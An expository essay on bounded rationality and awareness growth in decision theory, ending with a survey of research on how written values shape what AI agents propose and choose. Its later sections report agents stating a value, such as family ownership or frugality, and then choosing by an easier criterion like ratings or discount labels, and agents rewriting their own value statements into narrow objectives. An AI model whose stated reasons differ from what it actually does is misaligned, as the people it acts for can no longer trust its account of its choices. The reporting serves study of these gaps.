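Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that meets an aspiration, doesn't require knowing every option in advance. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next.

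In the kitchen, an aspiration of 5.65 leads to the same choices as the calculation, because 0.5 × (5.85 − 5.65) equals what the man loses by searching. With it, he would stop at the bowl if he ignored his wife's anger and keep looking if he counted it. With an aspiration of 5.4 he would stop in both cases, and with 5.8 he would search in both. So satisficing lets him skip the calculation, but it works well only if his aspiration is about right.

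### Deciding how to decide

Calculating whether to search also takes time. If the man ignores his wife's anger, an unnecessary search leaves him only 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025 worse off on average. If the time spent calculating is a loss of 0.05, he would do better to guess. But he can't know that without doing the calculation, unless he first decides whether it is worth doing, and that decision raises the same question.

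This is the regress objection to treating thought as one more thing to optimise. Economists often model a person with limited abilities as choosing the best procedure for someone with those limits, but choosing that procedure may be as hard as the original problem. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) followed the regress through every finite level and beyond. He showed that it leads to a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of improving that perception. In this model the agent must choose whichever option seems best, so economists can describe limited agents as optimising without contradicting themselves.

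Lipman's result gives the man no rule for when to stop thinking. It also concerns perceived options, so a way of searching that never occurs to him is missing from his list, just as the float test is. Mongin discusses the regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, where he questions the assumption, which even theorists of bounded rationality tend to accept, that optimising is always rational. Others look for what makes it reasonable to stop at some level. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) counts "Have I worked out enough alternatives to choose from?" among the questions that start the regress, and Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, seeks a single solution to this and related puzzles.

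The objection defeats the demand that people justify every method of deciding before they use it, but it is less of a threat to the weaker demand that their methods in fact serve them well. The man may just be in the habit of giving kitchen problems a minute's thought. The habit ends the regress, and he can judge it later by how his breakfasts turned out. To do this he needs some view of what a bad breakfast is, so his values can help him revise the habit even if they played no part in forming it.

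### When the list grows

If the man does think of the float test, his table gains a row. Awareness growth is coming to consider a state, an option or a consequence that was missing before. Conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning, removes states instead of adding them. When someone learns that an event E has happened, they rule out every state in which it did not and divide the remaining probabilities by P(E). The rule does not determine a probability for a state that was not assigned one before.

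In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a way to handle the addition of new options and possibilities. In one of their examples, from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not conceive of a link between them.

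In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the consequence of every act. Suppose the hospital board is considering numbered tickets and an interpreter, and thinks each will either help or make no difference. There are then 2² = 4 states. If someone points out that either measure might make things worse, there are three consequences and 3² = 9 states, the old four and five new ones. If someone instead proposes using the empty room, there are three acts and 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two.

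Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If P is the probability before the discovery and P′ the probability after it, then for any two events A and B that the person already took seriously,

P(A) / P(B) = P′(A) / P′(B)

Suppose Ruth wonders why a patient missed an appointment, and it then occurs to her that he may not have been able to read the letter.

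| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He forgot | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| His bus was late | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| He was too ill | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| He could not read the letter | not considered | 0.20 |

Forgetting is still twice as likely as a late bus. If Ruth later learns that the patient reads English well, she can remove the last row and divide the other probabilities by 0.8, which restores the values in her first column. In this case, awareness growth is conditionalisation in reverse. But the rule doesn't determine whether the new cause should get a probability of 0.20 or 0.02, or explain why she thought of it.

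Karni and Vierø also assume that discoveries leave people's preferences among lotteries unchanged. That would be reasonable for most people who discover a new brand of coffee, but less so for someone who learns how farms treat animals and then stops wanting steak.

### Counterexamples to the rule

The philosopher Anna Mahtani (2020) tests the rule with two stories in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 each to the landlord and Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise there might be another tenant. The rule requires you to keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

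A natural repair is to keep only the ratio between the landlord's probability and Bob's the same. You might then give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6, which seems right.

In the other story, you believe that the tails side of a fair ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. A new picture on the tails side doesn't make tails more likely, so heads should stay at 0.5 and Stonehenge's probability should come out of the lion's. The same repair would instead give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, which wrongly raises tails to 0.6.

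The old probabilities have the same pattern in both stories, but the right responses differ. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right response in both. She thinks people have attitudes even to possibilities they are not conscious of, and that these attitudes show in how surprised they would be. Meeting another tenant would hardly surprise you on a first visit to what looks like shared housing, but it would astonish you if you had been close friends with both men for years. On this view, what someone should believe after a discovery depends partly on attitudes that were missing from their list of possibilities.

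In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson add cases in which the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Someone sees their partner, who was supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party. The affair should now seem less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, so the ratio of their probabilities changes.

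In another case, a person deciding whether to go to the cinema realises that foreign-language films differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably picks films with easy language, which the person associates with thrillers. Suppose the person first gave thrillers and comedies a probability of 0.5 each. They now think there is an 80 per cent chance that the film's language is easy, and that 70 per cent of easy films and 40 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, although they have learned nothing new about tonight's film.

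Thinking of a new option can have the same effect on the order of the old ones. Thinking of the float test might remind the man that old eggs float, and that this box has been in the cupboard for weeks. If he then lowers the probability that the egg is good from 0.95 to 0.8, the saucer overtakes the bowl by 5.3 to 4.8, even before he counts his wife's anger.

Defenders can split such cases into two steps, a discovery that leaves the ratios unchanged and then an ordinary change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing in the stories prompts a separate second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different pair of stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can settle the second.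 Pettigrew examined the standard arguments for conditionalisation and found that they support the same response to evidence but different rules for awareness growth. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original model so that a discovery can rule out old states. Reverse Bayesianism now looks like a good description of discoveries that have no bearing on the old possibilities, such as Ruth's, rather than a general requirement of rationality.

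### "Something I have not thought of"

A person could prepare for discoveries by adding a state called "something else" to the decision table, which philosophers call a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson object to a version meant to cover every possibility the person has missed, because understanding it would require some grasp of the set of all possibilities, including those the person can't describe. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism against this kind of objection. She argues that awareness grows when a person becomes better able to tell possibilities apart, so every discovery divides up something already there.

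Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for people who suspect that they are missing something. Their main example is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose a policy-maker thinks the plan would be 10 units better than doing nothing in every case she can foresee. She also assigns a probability of 0.1 to something unforeseen happening, in which case she expects the plan to be 100 units worse. The plan's expected advantage is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she should reject it even though it does better in every case she can foresee.

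Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a model that assigns a utility to consequences that nobody can yet imagine and that may not exist. Real people find it hard to choose sensible numbers for such a model. In the fault-tree experiments, for example, people gave far too little probability to "all other problems".

Steele and Stefánsson also defend the rule that people who expect their awareness to grow should set today's probability equal to the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. If Ruth thinks that a morning's discussion is equally likely to leave her 80 per cent or 40 per cent confident in the ticket system, she should be 60 per cent confident now. The same applies to expected utility, so a board that expects further thought to lower its opinion of a plan should lower that opinion now.

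A catch-all is harder to use for options than for states, because a person has to settle what "some other act" is before carrying it out, whereas the world can turn out in a way nobody foresaw. The most the man in the kitchen can do is search for another option, which he can start immediately. Steele and Stefánsson presume that limited awareness of options works like limited awareness of states, but they leave open whether options raise special puzzles because people can bring them about at will.

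### Building small worlds into the theory

Other theorists change the structure of the decision problem. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, start from a large collection of events and let the decision-maker form a separate small world for each group of related decisions. A small world is a set of events, exactly one of which will happen. Ruth might use "busy morning" and "quiet morning" to plan the queue, and "the authority has money left" and "it has none" to plan a grant application. Conditions like Savage's hold within each small world, so the events in each have ordinary probabilities.

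In Savage's framework, Ruth could always combine her two small worlds into a single table with four states. Gyntelberg and Hansen also allow for events that no single small world can contain together. They use this to explain the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. A further condition makes a guaranteed consequence equally good in every context, so a change of context can't by itself alter how much Ruth values it.

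In a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, which Karni and Vierø describe, how someone divides up the possibilities affects the probabilities they assign. Each event has a level of support, and its probability is its share of the total. If a driver gives "battery" a support of 2 and "everything else" 3, the battery has a probability of 40 per cent. If the driver instead thinks separately of a flat battery and a corroded terminal, and gives each 1.5, the battery's share rises to 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. People judging a fault tree likewise gave a branch a higher total probability when it was divided.

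Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a limited description leads to the same choice as a complete one. They found a sufficient condition, which is that utility has the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂

Here u₁ depends only on the choices and events the person has considered, u₂ depends only on those they have overlooked, and k is a constant, restricted so that nothing overlooked can reverse the order of the considered outcomes. If k is zero, this is enough. Otherwise the considered events must also be independent of the overlooked ones.

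Savage's Jones fails both tests when he overlooks his holiday, because the holiday would reverse his ranking of the two cars and is more likely in a dry summer. His neighbour Smith passes, because a convertible is worth the same to her wherever she takes it. People can also pass when only money is at stake. Someone whose willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how rich they are can bet on the weather without thinking about their shares, provided the weather and the value of the shares are unrelated.

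People may also list the right options and states but not know which consequences to write in the table. Bradley calls this option uncertainty. Savage's framework requires each option to have a definite consequence in each state, but people may be unable to assign one, either because the world is not deterministic or because they can't list all the conditions that matter. Amir may know that the morning will be busy but not what will happen if patients use the empty room.

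Mareile Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes option uncertainty from not knowing the probabilities and from having an incomplete list of states. She shows that people who dislike option uncertainty tend to keep the status quo if they are certain what it brings. The board might therefore keep the present queue because it thinks it knows how the queue works, but it may be wrong. Until Ruth described the old man who had waited since nine, most members could have believed that the queue treated everyone alike.

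All of these theories still start from something that a person, or a theorist, has already put together.

| Source | What the theory adds | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Karni and Vierø | A rule for probabilities after a discovery | The discovery itself, and preferences that survive it |
| Steele and Stefánsson | Room for unspecified possibilities | The person's ends, and a rough sense of what may be missing |
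| Gyntelberg and Hansen | A small world for each context | All the events, acts and consequences from which to build it |
| Grant and Quiggin | Conditions under which an incomplete description is good enough | An observer who knows what the person has overlooked |
| Drechsler | A reason for keeping to the status quo | The options, and certainty about what the status quo brings |

Binmore's *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) has a similar limit. He gives upper and lower probabilities to events that have no ordinary probability, but someone has to name the events first.

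### What an option is

Whether the float test was an option before the man thought of it depends on what counts as an option. Economists often count whatever is available in the world. For instance, when they infer that readers prefer best-sellers to other books, they assume all of those books were options for the readers. On this view, the man had the option all along and missed it.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012) that a person's options are the decisions they are able to make. Ruth can't be sure of persuading the health authority to pay for an interpreter, so if persuading it counted as an option, she could be advised to do something she can't do. She can decide to try, however the authority responds. Hedden's view suits a theory meant to guide people by what they believe. Arguably, it also means that someone who has never heard of float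 tests lacks the option of doing one, because they can't decide on it, though they can decide to think for another minute.

*Options as mentalia* (2026) defends a view like that of Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, on which options exist only as mental representations. A painter deciding what to paint is not picking from a set of pictures that already exist. The proposal explains why people choose from short lists although they could do endless things. It also distinguishes two ways in which a disadvantaged background can narrow a person's choices. Someone may never have imagined becoming a doctor, or may imagine it easily but believe that people like them can't do it. Information could help in the first case but may do little in the second.

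The mental view is more useful for explaining what people choose. But if a person's options were only the ones he represented, nobody could say that the man overlooked a better one. People can also represent options that don't exist. Amir, for example, may plan to use the empty room without knowing that another clinic has booked it. We can solve both problems by using "option" for what a person represents and "opportunity" for what the world allows. We can then say that the man chose the best of his options but missed a better opportunity. The expected-utility formula applies to his options, but we have to refer to opportunities to criticize how he drew up the list.

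### Whether one framing can be better than another

Bradley judges a description of a decision problem by the quality of the decisions it leads to and by the effort it takes. Listing more relevant features tends to improve the decisions, but people have limited time, and how much effort is justified depends on the stakes. He thinks several descriptions may be acceptable, and that a good decision theory should be usable with whichever one helps the person most.

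The omelet example shows how such a standard could work. If the man cares about his wife's anger as much as the values in the fuller table imply, that table is better by 0.15, the difference between the saucer and the bowl, minus the effort of the extra thought. If her anger matters too little to change his choice, the shorter table is better because it takes less effort.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest a related aim for organisations that use scenario planning, in which people map out very different futures before choosing. These organisations can try to reach a description that later discoveries would fill in without changing the relative probabilities, and hope that the ranking of their options would also stay the same.

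Critics can object that these standards are circular because each relies on what the person cares about. People use their values to judge the framing, but the framing affects which values come to mind. A planner who thinks only of sound housing will see that a slum clearance plan covers housing completely and conclude that nothing is missing.

The studies of missing objectives suggest that people's values extend beyond the problem in front of them, so the circle need not be vicious. The students had values that their first description of the decision left out, and those values could give them reason to question it. The planner may likewise care about keeping families together in other parts of life, and can ask whether the plan serves that value too.

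Values help less in finding a better framing than in comparing two already found. Until the man thinks of his wife, he can't use his concern for her to see that the short table is worse. At most, that concern can make him uneasy enough to keep looking, and the value of looking then depends on guesses about q and what he might find.

The standard is also relative to the person. Amir and Ruth may each have the better description of the clinic by their own values, and decision theory doesn't rank one above the other. Bradley accepts this and wants to advise people given their own understanding of the problem, not tell them what the problem really is. Anyone who thinks Ruth's framing is simply better has to make the moral argument that fairness matters more in a waiting room than Amir believes.

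A new framing is harder to evaluate when it changes the person's values. Someone who starts to see farm animals as fellow creatures may judge this new description of dinner better by their new values but pointless by their old ones. One answer is to use the values they would hold after carefully considering both descriptions. But a vivid framing can mislead people. An official who hears a district called diseased may come to care less about its residents and still endorse that view on reflection. A critic who accepts the first person's change of mind but rejects the official's has to judge which of them now sees the situation more accurately, and can't do that just by checking whether each person's values are coherent.

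## Values in AI agents with open-ended tasks

The hospital board could also give its problem to an AI agent. A language-model agent combines a model that writes text with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It reads its instructions, makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan. Many systems produce several plans and select one by running tests or having a model compare them. People do something similar when they evaluate the few options that come to mind.

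Suppose the board asks the agent to reduce the average wait. Using the empty consulting room would help, so an agent that ranks plans by the average wait will favour it. Numbered tickets would stop quiet patients from losing their place but leave the average unchanged, so the agent would have no reason to try them. Even if only the average matters, the agent must decide whether to change the forms, the rota or the appointment times, and whether to adjust the present system or design a new one. It can rank these plans by score once it has proposed and tested them, but it must first choose which to try, and it may run out of time before it reaches the best one.

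### The limit on selection

Suppose that only one kind of plan would really help, and that each proposal has a probability p of being that plan. If the agent makes k independent proposals, they all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them is good, which *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calls coverage, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance that one proposal is good | 5 proposals | 20 proposals | 50 proposals |
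|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Even a perfect evaluator can pick a good plan only if the agent has proposed one. With five proposals that each have a 2 per cent chance of being good, it fails more than 90 per cent of the time. If the agent's values led it to search in a more promising place, where each proposal had a 20 per cent chance, the same evaluator would succeed 67 per cent of the time. The agent would need about 55 proposals at 2 per cent to do as well.

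Real evaluators also approve some bad plans. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that this matters little when a system makes few proposals, but that success reaches a ceiling when the system makes many. An evaluator's approval is also more reliable when more of the proposals are good. Suppose an evaluator approves 90 per cent of good plans and 5 per cent of bad ones. If 20 of 1,000 plans are good, it approves 18 good plans and 49 bad ones, so only 27 per cent of the approved plans are good. If 200 are good, it approves 180 good plans and 40 bad ones, so 82 per cent of the approved plans are good.

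Software repair lets researchers measure both kinds of failure, because hidden tests show which repairs work. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on a standard set of repair tasks. The model solved 67.0 per cent of them with a single attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0 per cent of tasks, and a selector that could not see the hidden tests chose a correct one on 76.4 per cent. The selector therefore missed a correct repair on 2.6 per cent of tasks, while the model produced no correct repair on 21 per cent.

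If every attempt had a 67 per cent chance of success on every task, eight attempts would almost never all fail. The model must have had little or no chance on some tasks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these blind spots, and more attempts do not help with them. An agent that never thinks about who gets called first may have a blind spot for numbered tickets, and making fifty proposals instead of five would then not help.

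Proposals from one model may also resemble each other, which gives the evaluator fewer real alternatives than it seems to have. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, on a set of 26,000 open-ended queries, models tended to repeat themselves and different models produced very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which would naturally differ more. They also found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still passed the threshold for similarity. They leave open whether the effect is real, but found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

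A model's proposals may also lean towards some ideal before anyone gives it a value statement. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' sampled answers shifted from what was statistically likely towards what was ideal under some value system. People's first thoughts about everyday quantities shift in a similar way, though the models' ideals did not always match people's.

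*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether stricter checking makes up for weak proposals. A very small language model proposed 20 rules for one of two problems, scheduling factory orders or deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside units. The researchers put the model's rules and 20 random rules through the same three increasingly strict checks, and repeated this 100 times for each problem. Stricter checking did not increase the model's advantage over the random rules, and on the vehicle problem the strictest check reduced it from 0.10 to 0.06. A later analysis found that combining the model's rules with the random ones would have significantly improved the schedules. The best random rule beat the model's best in roughly half of the comparisons.

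This is limited evidence about stronger agents. The model had only half a billion parameters, the researchers had not planned the analysis of combined proposals, and on the vehicle problem the three checks caught nearly the same number of faulty rules. But in this case, a wider set of proposals would have helped more than a stricter evaluator.

### Coding agents with written values

The most direct experiment on how values affect what agents try is *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, by Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026). They gave coding agents short value statements and compared the programs the agents wrote. The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts ten basic human values into four broad types that form two opposing pairs: openness to change and conservation, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

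The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through the company's coding tool. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. In every session, the agent read a log of earlier work, chose the one change that would most advance its values, made it, tested it and saved the result. It had no other memory of earlier sessions, and it did not know that other agents had different values.

The experiment had two controls. One replaced the value statement with a sentence saying that the agent had no inherent values. The other used a placebo of similar length about pleasures such as birdsong and the smell of rain. Ten runs of each of the six conditions on each of six tasks gave a total of 360 runs and 5,400 sessions.

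The tasks were:

- drawing a polygon that catches as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible
- packing circles into a square
- deciding whether two records describe the same product
- playing the tile game 2048
- finding formulas that fit scientific data
- playing a version of Tetris that has only the S and Z pieces

The agents could test their programs on practice data, and the researchers scored the final versions on data the agents had never seen.

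The table gives the pooled results. The researchers first put scores from different tasks on a common scale. The effect is the chance that a run with the statement outscored a run without values, minus the chance of the reverse. The p value is the chance of a gap in average scores at least as large as the one observed if the statements made no difference.

| Statement | Part of its advice | Effect | p |
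|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | try a rewrite or a different algorithm before a small tweak | +0.38 | under 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | raise the score and beat the standing record | +0.08 | 0.65 |
| Placebo | none about the work | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Self-transcendence | write code others can follow, and take only a fair share of the machine | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Conservation | take the smallest well-tested step and reuse what works | −0.27 | 0.003 |

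If there were no ties, an effect of +0.38 means the openness run won about 69 per cent of the comparisons, and −0.27 means the conservation run won about 37 per cent. When the two runs were compared with each other, the openness run won about 79 per cent of the time.

The effects varied between tasks. Openness had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, but agents given it scored significantly higher than agents without values only on the polygon and circle-packing tasks. In 2048, self-enhancement had the highest average, at 132,455 points. Agents without values averaged 126,177, openness 120,805 and self-transcendence 78,627. On circle packing, however, self-transcendence did significantly better than no values. The placebo also lowered scores in 2048, which suggests that even irrelevant text can hurt performance. Liang and colleagues did not adjust for their many comparisons,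 so the pooled results are more reliable than those for any single task.

### What the agents built

On the polygon task, all ten conservation agents ended with programs that built the shape out of columns and adjusted where each column began and ended. All ten openness agents moved to methods that could make shapes columns can't represent, either by adding or removing individual cells or by finding a boundary with a technique called a graph cut. The openness programs averaged 571,927 points, compared with 550,220 for programs from agents without values and 511,544 for the conservation programs. The human who won the original programming contest scored 566,997. When agents with the same statement split between the two approaches, those using the less restricted one scored higher on average, so the openness agents' advantage probably came largely from trying different methods.

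On circle packing, most agents used the same basic technique to improve a packing but differed in how they came up with packings to improve. Most openness programs kept a population of packings or combined parts of different ones, but none of the conservation programs did either.

The programs were fairly similar after the first session and diverged in later ones. Each session started from the code the last one had saved, so an early choice affected which later changes were easy to make. On the polygon task, the final openness programs averaged 1,771 lines, compared with 949 without values and 395 for conservation. AI reviewers rated the openness code harder to maintain on both tasks they studied. The score did not measure maintainability, so a company that has to maintain the program for years might reasonably prefer the conservation version.

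Liang and colleagues also made a version of the 2048 task in which the agents could adjust settings but not replace the game-playing engine. The gap between the highest and lowest average was 1.81 standard deviations when the agents could write the whole program, and 0.70 with the fixed engine. This fits the idea that values matter more when a task is more open-ended. But this is only one task, and scores with the fixed engine barely changed from session to session, so there may have been little left for any instruction to improve. More freedom also let values hurt performance more, as self-transcendence's low score in 2048 shows.

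### When agents revised their own values

In another experiment on the polygon task, agents could rewrite their value statements in every session.

| Starting statement | Average with fixed values | Average with revisable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
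| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. On a preliminary reading, most revised statements became highly specific to the task and they tended to grow to several times their original length, becoming less like values and more like fixed objectives.

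Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. The openness statement, which a language model drafted and the researchers carefully edited, did best, while neither of the two statements that a research agent derived from published AI research did better than no values. These results support human oversight if the aim is a high score. They are weaker evidence about whether agents would revise their values to be morally better. The agents that started with conservation improved their scores by changing their statement, but nobody judged whether the new values were good.

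### Values or search instructions

The openness statement includes "prefer the bold transformation", followed by examples such as a rewrite or a different algorithm. The conservation statement includes "bank it and stop". These are close to instructions about how to search, which a programmer could follow without caring about novelty or security. It isn't surprising that agents told to try new algorithms tried more of them.

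The statements resemble values in one way, since the same text applied to six unrelated tasks without mentioning any of them. But Keeney defines values as principles for evaluating results, and much of the openness statement concerns how to work. A better test would be to compare the openness statement with plain search advice, such as "try a different algorithm in each session", to see whether the language of values adds anything.

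The self-transcendence statement is closer to a moral value, because it is about caring for strangers as much as for people the agent can picture. It improved some results and worsened others, both by a good deal, but the practical advice it also contains could explain this. The advice to take only a fair share of a shared machine may have led agents to use less of the one second of computing time they had for each game of 2048. The advice to use one rule for every case may have helped programs pack numbers of circles they had not practised on. The researchers did not test either explanation.

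Rewording the openness statement also affected scores. The researchers rewrote it as a set of rules, as a matter of outcomes and as a description of character, while keeping its preference for bold changes. On the polygon task, these versions averaged 559,659, 561,063 and 566,676, respectively. All three scored higher than no values but lower than the original, significantly so for the first two. The rewrites were about forty words longer, so length may explain some of the difference. A person who really valued novelty would probably not care much less about it after reading a reworded description.

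The control without values is also not entirely neutral, because those agents read that they had no inherent values and then that they should choose the change that most advanced their values. The placebo reduces this concern, because it gave agents something to value and still had almost no pooled effect.

Liang and colleagues put the value statement in the agent's prompt rather than training the value into the model. The framework restored the statement before every session, and without it an agent would have relied on whatever dispositions the model had from training. They contrast their method with Constitutional AI, in which developers use written principles to train the model itself. A trained value might affect an agent's proposals even when its instructions don't mention it, and it might be harder to remove. The experiment doesn't show whether either is true, but it does show that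 a short text can change which approaches an agent tries while the task, the score and the model stay the same.

The effect also depended on the model. On the polygon task, openness still outscored conservation on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, by 478,869 points to 393,062. On Haiku, which is cheaper still, the two scored about the same, with openness at 292,861. Telling an agent to make bold changes may help only if the agent can carry them out.

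A clearer test of values would give the agent a statement of a value without any guidance on how to work. For example, an agent could read that it cares about people with old, slow computers. If it then proposed lighter programs without being advised to, the value would have led it to that option, just as John's wish to live near the ocean led him to look for firms there.

### Naming a value without acting on it

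Agents don't always act on the values in their instructions. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car, on copies they had built of six kinds of website. The agents acted for an invented user called Sarah. Some instructions included one of her values, such as tradition or frugality, and others included a concrete preference, such as vegan food. The researchers analysed 427 completed runs. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

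Values changed what the agents looked at. Agents given a value to interpret tended to compare more items and explain how an option fitted the value, while agents given a concrete preference usually went straight to a matching filter or search term. For instance, one agent given Sarah's value of tradition searched café descriptions for signs of family ownership.

But agents often mentioned a value and then used an easier criterion. Some said they would look for a family-owned café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Others talked about sustainability but bought the item with the bigger discount. One reasoned that organic milk was innovative. When Sarah valued frugality, agents buying headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount label, even when comparable pairs without the label cost less.

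Labels such as "best seller" and "deal" also shortened the search. With a value in its instructions, GPT-4o averaged 2.60 steps on tasks with these labels and 5.86 on tasks without them. The labels appeared on only six of the 14 tasks, and some tasks take longer than others, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for task type. Runs that acted on the stated value took about 1.8 more steps on average than runs that went against it. This correlation doesn't show that making an agent search longer would make it follow the value.

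Agents given no value or preference in their instructions still favored certain products, choosing mostly by price and popularity. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40 per cent available, and the shoes averaged $44.26, compared with $50.09 for all suitable shoes. Without a clear price cue, they often relied on ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret this as a default preference for frugality and conformity, but the agents may simply tend to take the first option that is easy to justify, and there were only 55 of these runs.

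Similar gaps appear when models give advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) studied 4,941 situations where someone wants guidance in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. A model first rated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage. It then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. The researchers scored how well the values in the advice matched the ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random answers scored about 0.30.

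| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

When the models reasoned before giving advice, the match between the values they approved of and the values in their advice fell for three of the four. Values such as achievement and power often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because good advice about a quarrel with a friend need not touch on every value the model approves of. The scores also depend on another model that detected values in the text, and its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with those of human annotators.

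Rakshit and colleagues then tried correcting the models, and found that checking and rewriting the finished advice improved the match more reliably than correcting the reasoning. However, the correcting system used the same value detector as the measurement, so some of the improvement may have come from wording the detector recognised. Rewriting can also leave the advice much the same. For example, an agent could add a sentence about fairness to its plan for the empty room and still never suggest tickets.

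### Values in proposing and in evaluating

A designer can use values to guide an agent's proposals, to evaluate them, or both. The coverage formula shows how the effects of these two uses can differ. Suppose that values raise the chance that a proposal is good from 2 to 20 per cent. Suppose also that an evaluator with the right values always recognises a good proposal, while one without them picks at random.

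| Where the values are | Success with 5 proposals | Success with 20 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2% | 2% |
| Evaluating only | 9.6% | 33% |
| Proposing only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 67% | 99% |

Values help more in proposing than in evaluating when there are five proposals, but more in evaluating when there are twenty, because an evaluator with the right values then has more to choose from. With either number, using values in both steps is far better than using them in only one. These figures are invented, and a real evaluator without the right values might do better or worse than chance.

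ValuePlanner, a system for a simulated household, uses values both to propose goals and to revise them. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated characters different weights for seven values, such as achievement and looking after the home. With no outside task, a language model proposed a series of goals to suit each character. A critic then looked for ways to serve the character's values better, and the first model revised its goals. A conventional planning program worked out the actions.

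Another language model scored how far the resulting behaviour served the character's values. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, close to three of the four rival systems, which scored 11.5 to 11.9. Two rounds of criticism raised its score to 14.61, and four rounds to 17.08. Evaluation clearly helped, though there were only ten scenarios and results varied widely. The critic's comments also led to new proposals, so it did more than select from a fixed list. Despite the higher score, ValuePlanner's behaviour reflected the character's priorities about as faithfully as its rivals' did, scoring 0.80 on that measure, within their range of 0.75 to 0.81.

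*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes a system that tries to predict what particular people will do, using records of reviews, conversations and movements from more than 15,000 people. One model proposes several actions that fit a person's values and situation. A separate model, trained on real behaviour, then picks the action that best matches the person's values.

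The untrained proposer predicted people's ratings in reviews with an accuracy of 0.22. Training it on real behaviour raised this to 0.43, and adding the separate evaluator raised it to 0.47. Most of the improvement came from better proposals, but the researchers added the evaluator last and might have found that it had a larger effect if they had added it to the untrained proposer. The test also measured how well the system predicts what people do, which is different from finding a good option that nobody has tried.

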